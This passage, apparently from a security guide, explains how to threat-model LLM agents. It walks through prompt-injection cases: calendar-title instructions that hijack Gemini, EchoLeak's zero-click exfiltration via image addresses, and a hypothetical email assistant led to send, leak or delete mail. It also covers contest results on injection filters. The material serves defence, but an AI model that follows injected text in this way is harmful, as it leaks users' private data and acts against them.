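They estimated that a set of five defences would reduce every risk to medium or below. This untested estimate depends on how much effort they assumed an attacker would need. It is also fragile, because the average score for stealing emails is 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If preparation took three weeks instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33 and stealing emails would again be a high risk.

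### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security company Spektion still described it as current in mid-2026.

The analyst gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of its surroundings, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. If B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten factors, then

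AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M represents existing defences and ranges from 1 down to 0.67. OWASP uses 0.97 as the default for T because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

The formula can rank a flaw above one with a higher B. Before defences, a flaw with B = 6.0 in a powerful agent (F = 8) scores 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 9.1, while a flaw with B = 7.5 in a simple assistant (F = 1) scores about 7.7. This is sensible because the same mistake does more damage in an agent that can send mail and change records.

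OWASP warns against averaging scores or giving much weight to decimals. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both critical, and a team should treat them as equally urgent. OWASP also requires CVSS version 4.0, so the healthcare tree's 7.5, a version 3.1 score, can't go into the formula.

Many serious threats come from a design choice rather than a published flaw, so they have no CVSS score for the system to start from. The GitHub leak, for example, involved no bug in the server's code. The system also lowers a score by at most a third, so the 9.1 above would fall only to 6.1 even if the team had made the attack impossible.

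None of the three methods includes a measurement of how often the model obeys an attacker. A team with test results should record them beside the score, along with the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. Without test results, a team can reasonably rank threats by the harm they would do if the model were deceived, then move up those that nothing else would stop.

### From a ranked threat to a boundary

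Ranking a threat becomes useful when the team chooses the boundary at which to block the attack. One of the attacks by Nassi and colleagues crossed several boundaries. The attacker put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini's calendar agent passed the titles to the orchestrator, the model that directs the other agents. The user then said "thanks", which made the phone's browser open an address containing the titles of six meetings.

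Google's design already stopped one agent from launching another and kept each agent's context private. The attack succeeded anyway because the orchestrator read the calendar agent's output. The team could intervene at any of these points:

| Boundary | Control | What happens if the model would obey the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender to calendar | Add invitations only from known senders | Strangers fail, but a colleague or a stolen account can succeed |
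| Calendar agent to orchestrator | Search titles for the "@" sign used to call other agents | The attack succeeds if different wording works |
| Calendar agent to orchestrator | Pass on times and a reference to each title, never its text | The orchestrator never reads the instruction |
| Orchestrator to browser | Once it has read outside text, require approval to open an address | The attack succeeds only if the user approves |
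| Browser to website | Open only addresses on a short approved list | The data stays in, unless an approved site can pass it on |

Nassi and colleagues suggest the "@" filter and a block on launching agents after the assistant has read outside data. They also suggest running the request with and without the outside data, and asking the user to confirm if the results differ. This comparison would probably flag many attacks, but also some ordinary requests, since the answer is often supposed to depend on the data.

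### Six design patterns

Several of these controls are examples of more general designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six such designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result, so text in tool results can't influence it. A shop's chatbot, for example, might send a customer a link to their last order or to the password page. This severely limits the agent, which can't summarise anything or handle a request that the developers didn't expect.

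In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Because the plan is fixed, a calendar event planted by an attacker can't add a third step, but it can still change what the email says. The fixed plan also means the agent can't choose its next step based on what it finds.

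In **map-reduce**, a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. The software then combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. Map-reduce doesn't suit tasks that require comparing documents in detail.

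The **dual LLM** design, which FIDES uses, pairs a planner with a quarantined model to keep untrusted text from reaching the planner. The planner therefore can't respond to anything unexpected in the text, and a reply drafted by the quarantined model may still contain whatever the attacker wanted.

In the **code-then-execute** design, the planner writes its whole plan as a program, as in CaMeL. This blocks the same attack path as the dual LLM design and also fixes in advance where each piece of data will go. The planner has to foresee every branch of the task, which is difficult for long jobs, and planted text can still alter the content of a message.

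In **context-minimisation**, the software removes text from the context window once the model no longer needs it. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give him a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software deletes the request before the model writes its answer, so the customer's words can't directly influence the reply. The deletion also removes legitimate details, such as a request for a short answer, and the pattern doesn't protect against instructions in the search results.

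For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and dual LLM. They expect little loss of usefulness, because an email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The FIDES tests suggest that the loss can be larger in practice.

These patterns leave a serious gap. If the user asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, searching the mailbox and sending a reply are both part of the legitimate plan. A hidden instruction can make the assistant search for extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The team therefore also needs a control that limits what data the assistant may send to that recipient.

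### Controls that hold and controls that lower the odds

A team can sort its controls by assuming that the model writes exactly what the attacker wants. Controls that would still prevent the harm are firm, while those that only make such output less likely are probabilistic.

| Firm, within its scope | Probabilistic |
|---|---|
| A credential that can't send mail | Training the model to resist injection |
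| A plan fixed before the agent reads outside text | A system prompt that forbids following instructions in emails |
| An answer that code restricts to yes or no | A filter that looks for attacks |
| Code that rejects recipients outside an approved list | Tags that mark text as data |
| Answers displayed without links or images | A person who approves each action |

A control is firm only within its scope. A fixed plan is a firm control on which tools run, but not on what an email says. Being ordinary code doesn't make a control firm either. The "@" filter gives the same result every time, but an attacker can try to word his instruction without the "@" sign.

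Probabilistic controls are still worth having. If a filter catches 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it might reduce p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.05% to 0.005%. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts then falls from 39% to about 5%, although an attacker can get back to 39% by sending ten times as many messages. Text refined against both the model and the filter could succeed more often than this. A firm control reduces p to zero for the path it covers.

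The healthcare tree understates the benefit of layering probabilistic controls. It scores a path by its hardest step, so adding human approval to the hardened system left the score at 5.3, even though a reviewer would probably stop some of the remaining attacks.

For threats with serious consequences, a team should look for a firm control first, then add probabilistic ones for whatever it doesn't cover. If no firm control is compatible with the task, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk should do so in writing. The team can also reduce the impact, for example by limiting payments.

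### When to do it again

A ranking describes one version of the system, so it can quickly go out of date. Nassi and colleagues reported the 14 attacks on Gemini to Google in February 2025. By the time the paper came out in August, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected prompts.

Four kinds of change should send a team back to its threat model:

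| Change | What may no longer be true | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | That planted text has no way to cause a certain harm | The tool-authority register and every path through the old and new tools together |
| New data connection | That only known people can write what the model reads | The source and data-exposure registers |
| Changed model | The measured success rates | The attack tests and every ranking that relies on them |
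| Changed permissions | The limit on what a hijacked model can reach | The tool-authority register, with a test of what the credential now allows |

Small changes can matter as much as large ones. An administrator who gives an assistant's account access to one more shared folder may not see this as a change to the AI system, so it helps to make a review part of the process for granting access. An updated connected tool counts as a new tool if the team hasn't checked what changed.

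Switching to a new model usually takes less work if the main controls hold whichever model is running. A credential without permission to send mail still protects the owner after the switch, but filters and prompts that the team tuned on the old model may work less well on the new one. OWASP ties its scores to the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and expects teams to reassess throughout a system's life. After a reassessment, the team may keep the agent running, restrict its features or withdraw it.

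## What does a threat model of an email assistant look like?

Suppose Maya's company wants to give her an email assistant. It can search and read her mail and attachments, and read her calendar. It can also draft, send and delete mail, create calendar events and save memories. In the first design, it does all this without asking for her approval. It can't search the web or open the company's files. Its answers appear as formatted text, which can include links and images.

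The attacker knows only one thing about Maya, her email address. The team assumes that he hasn't broken into her account, her computer or the email service, and that he can't send mail that really comes from her. He can send as many messages as he likes, and he chooses the display name, subject, text and attachments. The team also assumes he knows how the assistant works. Das and colleagues assume the same, because an attacker can set up a copy of a public product and practise on it.

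### The diagram

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into three main components. The model decides what to do next. The middleware, which is ordinary software, assembles the context window and carries out the model's tool requests. The email service stores, searches, sends and deletes messages. The model never accesses the mailbox directly, so the middleware and the email service can both refuse a request.

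The team adds the search index, the saved memories and the browser that displays the answers, then follows one request through the system:

1. Strangers' messages and invitations arrive in the mailbox and calendar.
2. Maya asks whether anything needs her attention today.
3. The middleware searches the index and copies the matching items into the context window, along with the system prompt, her saved memories and her question. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an index that covers subject lines, message bodies and attachments, so anything in the mailbox may reach the model this way.
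4. The model writes either a tool request or an answer.
5. The middleware passes tool requests to the email service with Maya's access token.
6. Her browser displays the answer and fetches any images in it from the web.
7. The middleware saves notes for later sessions.

This path crosses five trust boundaries: sender to mailbox, mailbox to context window, model to email service, display to web, and one session to the next. (The email service also runs the calendar, so requests to create events cross the same boundary as requests to send mail.)

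### The three registers

The source register is short because this assistant reads only mail, the calendar and its own notes:

| Source | Can the attacker write to it? | Can it reach the model when Maya asks about something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' mail and attachments | Yes | Yes, if the search picks it |
| Calendar invitations | Yes | Yes, if the calendar adds them automatically |
| Colleagues' mail | Indirectly, when they forward or quote him | Yes, if the search picks it |
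| Saved memories | Indirectly, if the assistant took a note from his email | Yes, in any later session |

A team might wrongly mark colleagues' mail as trusted because the senders are.

In the authority register, every tool uses the same token, which covers Maya's whole mailbox and calendar:

| Tool | Worst use | Can Maya undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read | Collects private mail and login codes | Not once the text has left |
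| Draft | Prepares a misleading message | Yes, by not sending it |
| Send | Sends private mail to a stranger, or a false request to a colleague | No |
| Delete | Removes a warning | Only if she notices before the bin empties |
| Create event | Emails a description to any guest | No |
| Save memory | Keeps the attacker's instruction | Yes, if she can see her notes |

Calendar programs usually email an invitation to each guest, so the tool for creating events can also send text to outsiders. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's permissions limit the harm an attacker can do through it. When the team removes a permission from this table, it can therefore also delete the threats in the next table that depend on that permission.

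The exposure register covers the data that could leave:

| Data | What a thief might want |
|---|---|
| Mailbox and attachments | Password resets, contracts, bank details |
| Calendar | Whom Maya is meeting and when she will be away |
| Saved memories | Personal details from earlier sessions |
| Current conversation | Anything she has just typed or pasted |

The data has four exits: a sent email, an event invitation, an image that loads automatically, and a link that Maya clicks.

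### Ten threats

The team can now trace paths from the sources to the exits and to the harmful actions:

| Threat | What happens | Boundary | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | A stranger's email directs the model, which has Maya's permissions | Mailbox to context window | Elevation of privilege |
| Theft by email | The assistant sends her private mail to the attacker | Model to email service | Information disclosure |
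| Leak through an invitation | It creates an event with private text and invites the attacker | Model to email service | Information disclosure |
| Leak through an image | Her browser requests an image whose address contains private text | Display to web | Information disclosure |
| Message in Maya's name | A colleague receives a false request from her real account | Model to email service | Spoofing |
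| Deleted warning | The assistant deletes a security alert | Model to email service | Tampering |
| False summary | It misreports what an email says | Mailbox to context window | Tampering |
| Planted memory | An instruction from one email affects later sessions | One session to the next | Tampering |
| Disputed action | Nobody can tell whether Maya or the assistant sent a message | Model to email service | Repudiation |
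| Flooded mailbox | Thousands of long messages use up the assistant's budget | Sender to mailbox | Denial of service |

Borrowed access does no harm by itself, but a planted memory and the six threats from theft by email to false summary usually depend on it. Borrowed access has its own row because a control at that boundary could weaken all seven.

Four of these threats can do serious damage without any data reaching the attacker. For example, someone already trying to get into Maya's bank account benefits if the assistant deletes the bank's alert, which may be the only sign of the attempt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that if the assistant can move mail, moving the alert to a folder the user rarely opens works nearly as well.

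An attacker could make the assistant send messages in the user's name, such as an email asking a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Checking the sender's address won't help, because the email comes from the user's real account. The email may also contain a new planted instruction for the coworker's own assistant. Letting an assistant email colleagues without approval would allow this attack, even though those emails stay inside the company.

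An attacker can cause an email assistant to write a false summary even if the assistant has no tools. Suppose a criminal emails Maya about a supplier's new bank account and hides an instruction in the email for the assistant to describe the change as already verified. If she read the email herself, she might notice the odd address and the lack of any verification. The summary removes those clues, and she may trust it because it comes from her own assistant.

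### Ranking the threats

The team has no test results for this assistant, so it ranks threats by the harm each would do if the attacker deceived the model. It then adjusts the order for how easily Maya could notice or undo the harm. The team leaves out borrowed access because it is a step towards the other threats.

The first column of ranks is for the original design. The second is for a design where the assistant can draft mail but not send it. The third is for one where it also can't invite guests to events.

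| Threat | Can send | Can only draft | Can only draft, and can't invite guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by email | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Leak through an invitation | 2 | 1 | – |
| Leak through an image | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Message in Maya's name | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Planted memory | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Deleted warning | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| False summary | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Disputed action | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Flooded mailbox | 9 | 9 | 8 |

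Theft by email ranks first in the original design because one message can carry whole attachments and can go out while Maya is asleep. An invitation usually carries less, and a web address even less. Theft through an image's web address also requires someone to open the answer, because the browser doesn't request the image until then.

Removing the send tool changes the ranking less than one might expect. Theft by email drops to seventh, since Maya would have to send a draft addressed to a stranger. But the assistant can still get text to the attacker through a calendar invitation, and the same tool can put a false request in a colleague's calendar.

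With no guests, an image is the only way data can still leave without Maya's help. A planted memory moves up to second because it can stay in place until she discusses something private, then make the assistant leak it through an image. Maya must now send a false message herself, so that threat drops below a deleted warning, which requires no action from her. False summaries also matter more in this version because Maya relies partly on what the assistant tells her when deciding which drafts to send.

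The draft-only limit is reliable only if the token itself can't send mail. Some email services grant drafting and sending under a single permission, so the middleware has to block sending for those services.

### Choosing the controls

The next table gives one main control for each threat and shows whether that control is firm, meaning it holds even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

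| Threat | Control | Is it firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | A separate model without tools reads outside mail and returns only dates, amounts or a choice from a list | For the choice of tools, but the answers may be false |
| Theft by email | Take away the permission to send | Yes, until Maya sends a bad draft |
| Leak through an invitation | Code rejects any event that has guests | Yes |
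| Leak through an image | The software shows answers without images or clickable links | Yes |
| Message in Maya's name | Maya reads and sends every message, including those to colleagues | No |
| Deleted warning | The assistant can move mail to the bin but not empty it, and code lists what it moved | Against permanent loss, but she may see the list too late |
| False summary | Code shows the sender's real address and the original text beside the summary | No |
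| Planted memory | The software saves only what Maya types | Yes, unless she pastes in a stranger's text |
| Disputed action | Code logs each tool call under the assistant's own identity | Yes, if the model can't edit the log |
| Flooded mailbox | The software limits how much it reads from each sender | No, since he can use many addresses |

The first three changes should be to remove the assistant's ability to send email, add guests and display images. These changes address the three highest risks in the original design, and Maya loses only some convenience. She has to press "send" and add guests herself, and open the original email to see a picture or follow a link. The separate model for outside mail takes more work to build and restricts what the assistant can summarise, so it might come later.

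If the company insists on automatic sending, the middleware can hold each message until Maya approves it. This is weaker than removing the permission. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing a message is much harder through a voice assistant than on a computer. Code should strip the invisible characters before Maya sees the draft, and a voice assistant should probably not send mail.

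Even with every control in place, Maya may believe a false summary or send a misleading draft. Someone with authority over the finance department should accept that risk in writing, or require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details.

### EchoLeak as a test

The EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot provides a real case against which to check this threat model. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both companies published the details on 11 June.

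Copilot could search the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that anything in its context window could leak, including the chat history. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click anything. It worked if she asked Copilot a question in the course of her work and Copilot retrieved the email. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had not affected any customers.

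The incident is a good test of the draft-only design in particular, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out. Each stage matches a row of Maya's threat model:

| Stage of EchoLeak | What failed | Row in Maya's model |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email arrived with instructions for the model | Microsoft's attack filter didn't recognise it | Borrowed access |
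| Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question | Nothing kept outside text apart from internal data | Borrowed access |
| The model put private data into a web address in its answer | Nothing stopped outside text from directing the use of that data | Borrowed access |
| The address stayed in the answer | The filter for outside links missed it | Leak through an image |
| The browser requested the address as an image | The list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that passed the request on | Leak through an image |
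| The answer didn't mention the email | The model decided which sources to name | False summary |

A typical analyst would most likely have missed the leak through an image. Most analysts would find theft by email by going through the list of tools, but displaying an answer isn't a tool call. It uses no credential, and the image request comes from the user's own browser. An analyst who thought of images might still have marked the threat as solved because there was a list of approved sites. To find the flaw, they would have needed to check whether any approved site could forward a request to another address. SearchLeak, the 2026 attack on Copilot's search feature, sent data out by the same kind of route a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, so this threat seems easy to miss even for a company that has seen it before.

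Showing answers without images or links would have stopped the data from leaving, but requiring approval to send mail would not have. Reddy and Gujral recommend several other defences, including tags around outside text, though the model can still ignore the tags. They also report that Microsoft's patches added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Excluding those communications is a much stronger control, but it would remove much of what Maya wants from an email assistant.

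This test has two limits. Anyone who writes a threat model today has probably heard of EchoLeak, so it isn't surprising that the rows match. Finding the row also wouldn't have been enough to protect Microsoft's customers. Ravia says that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, their administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. A company that buys an assistant can't change how it displays answers, so the control it lists for this row may be to ask the supplier about it or to wait.

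Microsoft and NIST also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists Microsoft's score as 9.3 out of 10 and NIST's as 7.5. Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker affect something beyond the vulnerable component, while NIST judged that it didn't. Adopting Microsoft's judgement on this point alone would raise NIST's score to 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from a small effect on data integrity that only Microsoft counted. The disagreement is therefore partly about where the trust boundary lies, which a diagram like Maya's is supposed to settle in advance.

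### How well do filters protect the mailbox?

None of the controls chosen for Maya relies on detecting malicious emails. One reason is EchoLeak, in which Microsoft's filter failed at the first stage. LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft organised with researchers from two European institutes, provides much more evidence.

Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it messages. To win a level, they had to make it send an email that the user hadn't requested. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) explains that the scenarios varied in how many emails the model read, where the attacker's message appeared among them, and whether the assistant retrieved it by default. Some also required the attacker to steal data from the inbox. Each scenario ran with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and with each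 of these defences:

- Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for attacks in the text.
- TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it has drifted from the user's task.
- A second language model that judges whether an email is an attack.
- Spotlighting, which marks emails as data so that the model can tell them apart from instructions.
- All four together.

The contestants knew which defence they faced and could adapt to it, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies. This made the contest harder than attacking a product that the attacker can test on their own account. The winner said he would have liked to see the replies.

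The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. A second began in March with two of the same scenarios and stronger defences, including a blocklist based on earlier attacks. Across both phases, *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were unique.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, worked out how far the submissions got:

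| Result | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| The email got past the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant called a tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| The attack succeeded completely | 0.81% | 0.34% |

Most of the emails that passed the defence never caused a tool call, so passing it was not enough for an attack to succeed. Some of these emails probably faced Spotlighting, which marks emails but doesn't block any. The low success rate in the last row includes many failed experiments by people who later succeeded, and it still amounts to about 3,300 successful attacks, so it doesn't show that the defences held. In the first phase, the two highest-scoring teams each solved 36 levels.

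The defences worked better together, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini in the second phase when all of them were active. However, the combination also raised the false alarm rate on genuine mail to about 10%. If Maya receives 50 genuine emails a day, the assistant would wrongly flag about five, and one of those might be the email she most needs to see. She would probably start to ignore the warnings or ask someone to turn the filters off. The result also comes from a contest with only $6,000 in prizes and covers just two scenarios and one older model, so a determined criminal might do better than the contestants.

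Both phases used a simulated assistant, but Wu and colleagues hijacked all 63 real email applications they tested.

Hashmi and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on the first phase could recognise successful attacks in the second. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The score was only 0.167 when the detector was trained and tested on a random mixture of both phases, and zero when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. Testing on a random mixture can therefore overstate how well a detector would handle later attacks.

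They found much higher scores at the last stage, after the assistant had called a tool. A detector trained on the first phase scored 0.939 at predicting whether the email would go to the attacker's chosen address and 0.814 at predicting whether it would have the right content. They conclude that defenders should check the details of a tool call separately from the wording of the email.

That advice is sound, but these scores support it only weakly. On another measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the same predictions scored only 0.625 and 0.668. The F1 scores may be high mostly because the address and content were often right, in which case a detector that always answered yes would also do well. A simpler reason to check the tool call is that the middleware can compare the recipient's address with a list Maya has approved, without predicting anything from the text.

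## How well do the methods find real threats?

The threat model for Maya's assistant lists ten threats, but nobody knows how many it should list, which makes any method hard to evaluate. Measuring recall, the share of a system's real threats that a method finds, requires a complete list of those threats, which no system has. Precision, the share of reported threats that are real, is also hard to measure because a reported threat that matches no known attack could be a false alarm or an attack that nobody has tried yet.

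Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, noted that the field had no agreed benchmark for threat models and no established measures of their quality. Researchers therefore grade methods against substitutes for the missing list:

| Substitute | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's threat model | Whether a method finds what the expert found | Experts disagree, overlook threats and work at different levels of detail |
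| Known flaws in a practice application | Whether a method finds flaws that certainly exist | It can't show whether the other threats on the list are real |
| A published list of categories | Whether a method considers each kind of threat | One vague entry can earn credit for a whole category |
| Another team's catalogue | How far two lists overlap | Both lists may lack the same threat |

Experts' threat models are a common substitute. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), for example, pairs such models with 100 designs for Amazon's cloud. Between them, the tests below use all four substitutes, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

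### Three methods on an email-processing system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues graded three methods (the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI) against OWASP's ten categories of risk for LLM applications. They used a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then writes a market report for each client. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers applied the methods themselves and scored only the four processes that use AI and the data flows into and out of them.

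| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
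| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vector databases, was marked as not applicable. Of the other nine, the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods were better at covering threats to the model's input than threats from its output, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. A team that used one of these methods would still need a tool-authority register and a list of exits.

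The scoring may explain some of the gaps. A supply-chain threat could lie in one of the six processes the researchers left out, and they gave no credit when the match with a category was unclear. They also compared the methods' output with a list rather than attacking the system, so a "no" in the table doesn't prove that a method missed a working attack. A "yes" can also overstate how useful a finding is. Both methods that covered prompt injection assigned it to all four AI processes, which doesn't tell a developer which part of an email to worry about.

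Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven questions, including effort and whether the method revealed threats they would have missed. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every question. But the raters had read a report about the methods and had not used them. The report included each method's coverage of the OWASP categories, so the ratings may partly reflect those scores.

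The developers' comments are more informative. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", although the company's system regularly processes PDFs from outsiders. Even an incomplete method can help a team that has never heard of the main threat. The developers also said that to adopt a method, they would need templates, a short training session and integration with the task-tracking software they already use.

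### ThreMoLIA on two vulnerable applications

Programs with known flaws provide a firmer standard for judging the methods. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two programs deliberately built with security flaws for people to practise on, in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known flaws in the test. VulnBank, an online bank with an AI customer-support feature, had 63, including 10 in that feature.

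The researchers compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool with ThreMoLIA, a retrieval-augmented system they developed. Microsoft's tool applies a fixed library of STRIDE threats to a data-flow diagram. ThreMoLIA uses the diagram along with design documents, earlier threat models and threat catalogues. Its language model, GPT-5 in this test, writes the threats, and a final step checks them.

The researchers gave both tools diagrams and a description of each application, and used the list of flaws only for scoring. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

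| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no extra documents | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, one round of extra documents | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two rounds | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two results above merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
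| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65 of the 70 flaws (92.9%). Microsoft's tool covered 39 (55.7%) and missed all ten AI flaws, presumably because its library has no entries for them.

ThreMoLIA's figure of 65 relies on extra documents and merged results. Without either, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70 flaws (75.7%), which is a fairer comparison with the 39 covered by Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA's advantage also extends beyond AI flaws. Its merged result covered 48 of VulnBank's 53 non-AI flaws, against 35 for Microsoft's tool.

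The output can also vary. After a second round of documents, coverage fell from 54 flaws to 52. The second list lacked six flaws that the first had covered but added four new ones, so the merged list covered 58. The researchers had already run each configuration three times and combined the results, so a team that runs such a tool once should expect gaps.

More seriously, the score ignores false alarms. It measures the percentage of known flaws that the tool's threats cover, so a tool that printed every published threat would score close to 100%. Adamov and colleagues reply that a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid, and that ThreMoLIA's final check removes threats the model has invented. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how much a security engineer would have to read.

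Two further reasons for caution are that the tool's own developers ran the test and that GPT-5 may have seen the two applications in its training data. The developers renamed the applications to reduce this second risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

In the pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), 41 participants judged possible threats to two systems, and the groups with advice from a language model reported more false threats than those without it. Most of the people who received this advice knew little about security, and all of them accepted the model's first answer. Models have improved since then, but beginners may be no better at noticing when a model is wrong.

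### STRIDE-GPT and a catalogue of payment threats

A third test compared an automated tool with a catalogue that researchers had compiled for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an AI shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. The protocol protects each purchase with digitally signed records of what the user authorised, but doesn't protect the text the agent reads before those records exist.

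*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses MAESTRO, the seven-layer framework for agents, to catalogue 48 threats to this protocol. One attack combines three of them. A user asks for a camera costing at most $50. An update to the agent's prompts has made it accept a merchant's reasons for exceeding the limit. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its quote tool returns a price range of up to $80. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant then charges $80 with every signature valid.

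The researchers then ran STRIDE-GPT, in which a language model writes a STRIDE threat model from a description of a system. They ran it with GPT-5.3 once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol and got 124 threats. A second model, GPT-5.5, compared each of the 48 catalogue threats with all 124. It scored a match as full if STRIDE-GPT's threats covered the affected part, the failure, its effect and the conditions for it, and as partial if they covered the main failure and its effect but missed a detail specific to the protocol.

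| Type of threat | Full match | Partial match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent is led to authorise | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Faking or misusing authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Corrupting software or trusted services | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or confusing transaction records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** | **48** |

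STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats (66.7%) at least partly, but only 19 (39.6%) in full. It did best on faked authority, which STRIDE has always covered under spoofing and elevation of privilege.

The judging was more careful than usual, but the researchers checked only the judge's 32 matches, one of which they changed from full to partial. They did not check the 16 threats for which the judge found no match. Two outside annotators reviewed those 16, but only to decide whether each was a valid threat and different from the matched ones. They didn't have STRIDE-GPT's list, so they couldn't notice a match the judge had missed, and the true coverage may be somewhat higher than 66.7%.

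A more important limitation is that Aviv and colleagues wrote the catalogue themselves, so the 66.7% measures how far STRIDE-GPT agreed with them. A threat that both they and STRIDE-GPT missed can't affect the score. All 124 of STRIDE-GPT's threats matched something in the catalogue, which suggests that the catalogue is broad, but may also mean that some of its entries are general enough to match almost anything.

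The result also can't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because the catalogue came from researchers who had studied the protocol in detail, whereas STRIDE-GPT ran automatically once per design. In a fair comparison, equally skilled people would apply each framework for the same amount of time.

The researchers demonstrated only the eight threats in the catalogue that they rated most serious. They used a test system they had built themselves, because no complete public version of the protocol existed.

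They also built a scanner that searches an implementation for threats in the catalogue, and tried it on 18 threats in their test system. With all its checks switched on, it found 14. The four it missed were all threats in which text or context manipulates what the agent does, such as a poisoned tool description. It found five of the nine threats of this kind and all nine of the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that these threats can be hard to find in a real system even for a tool that already has them on its list.

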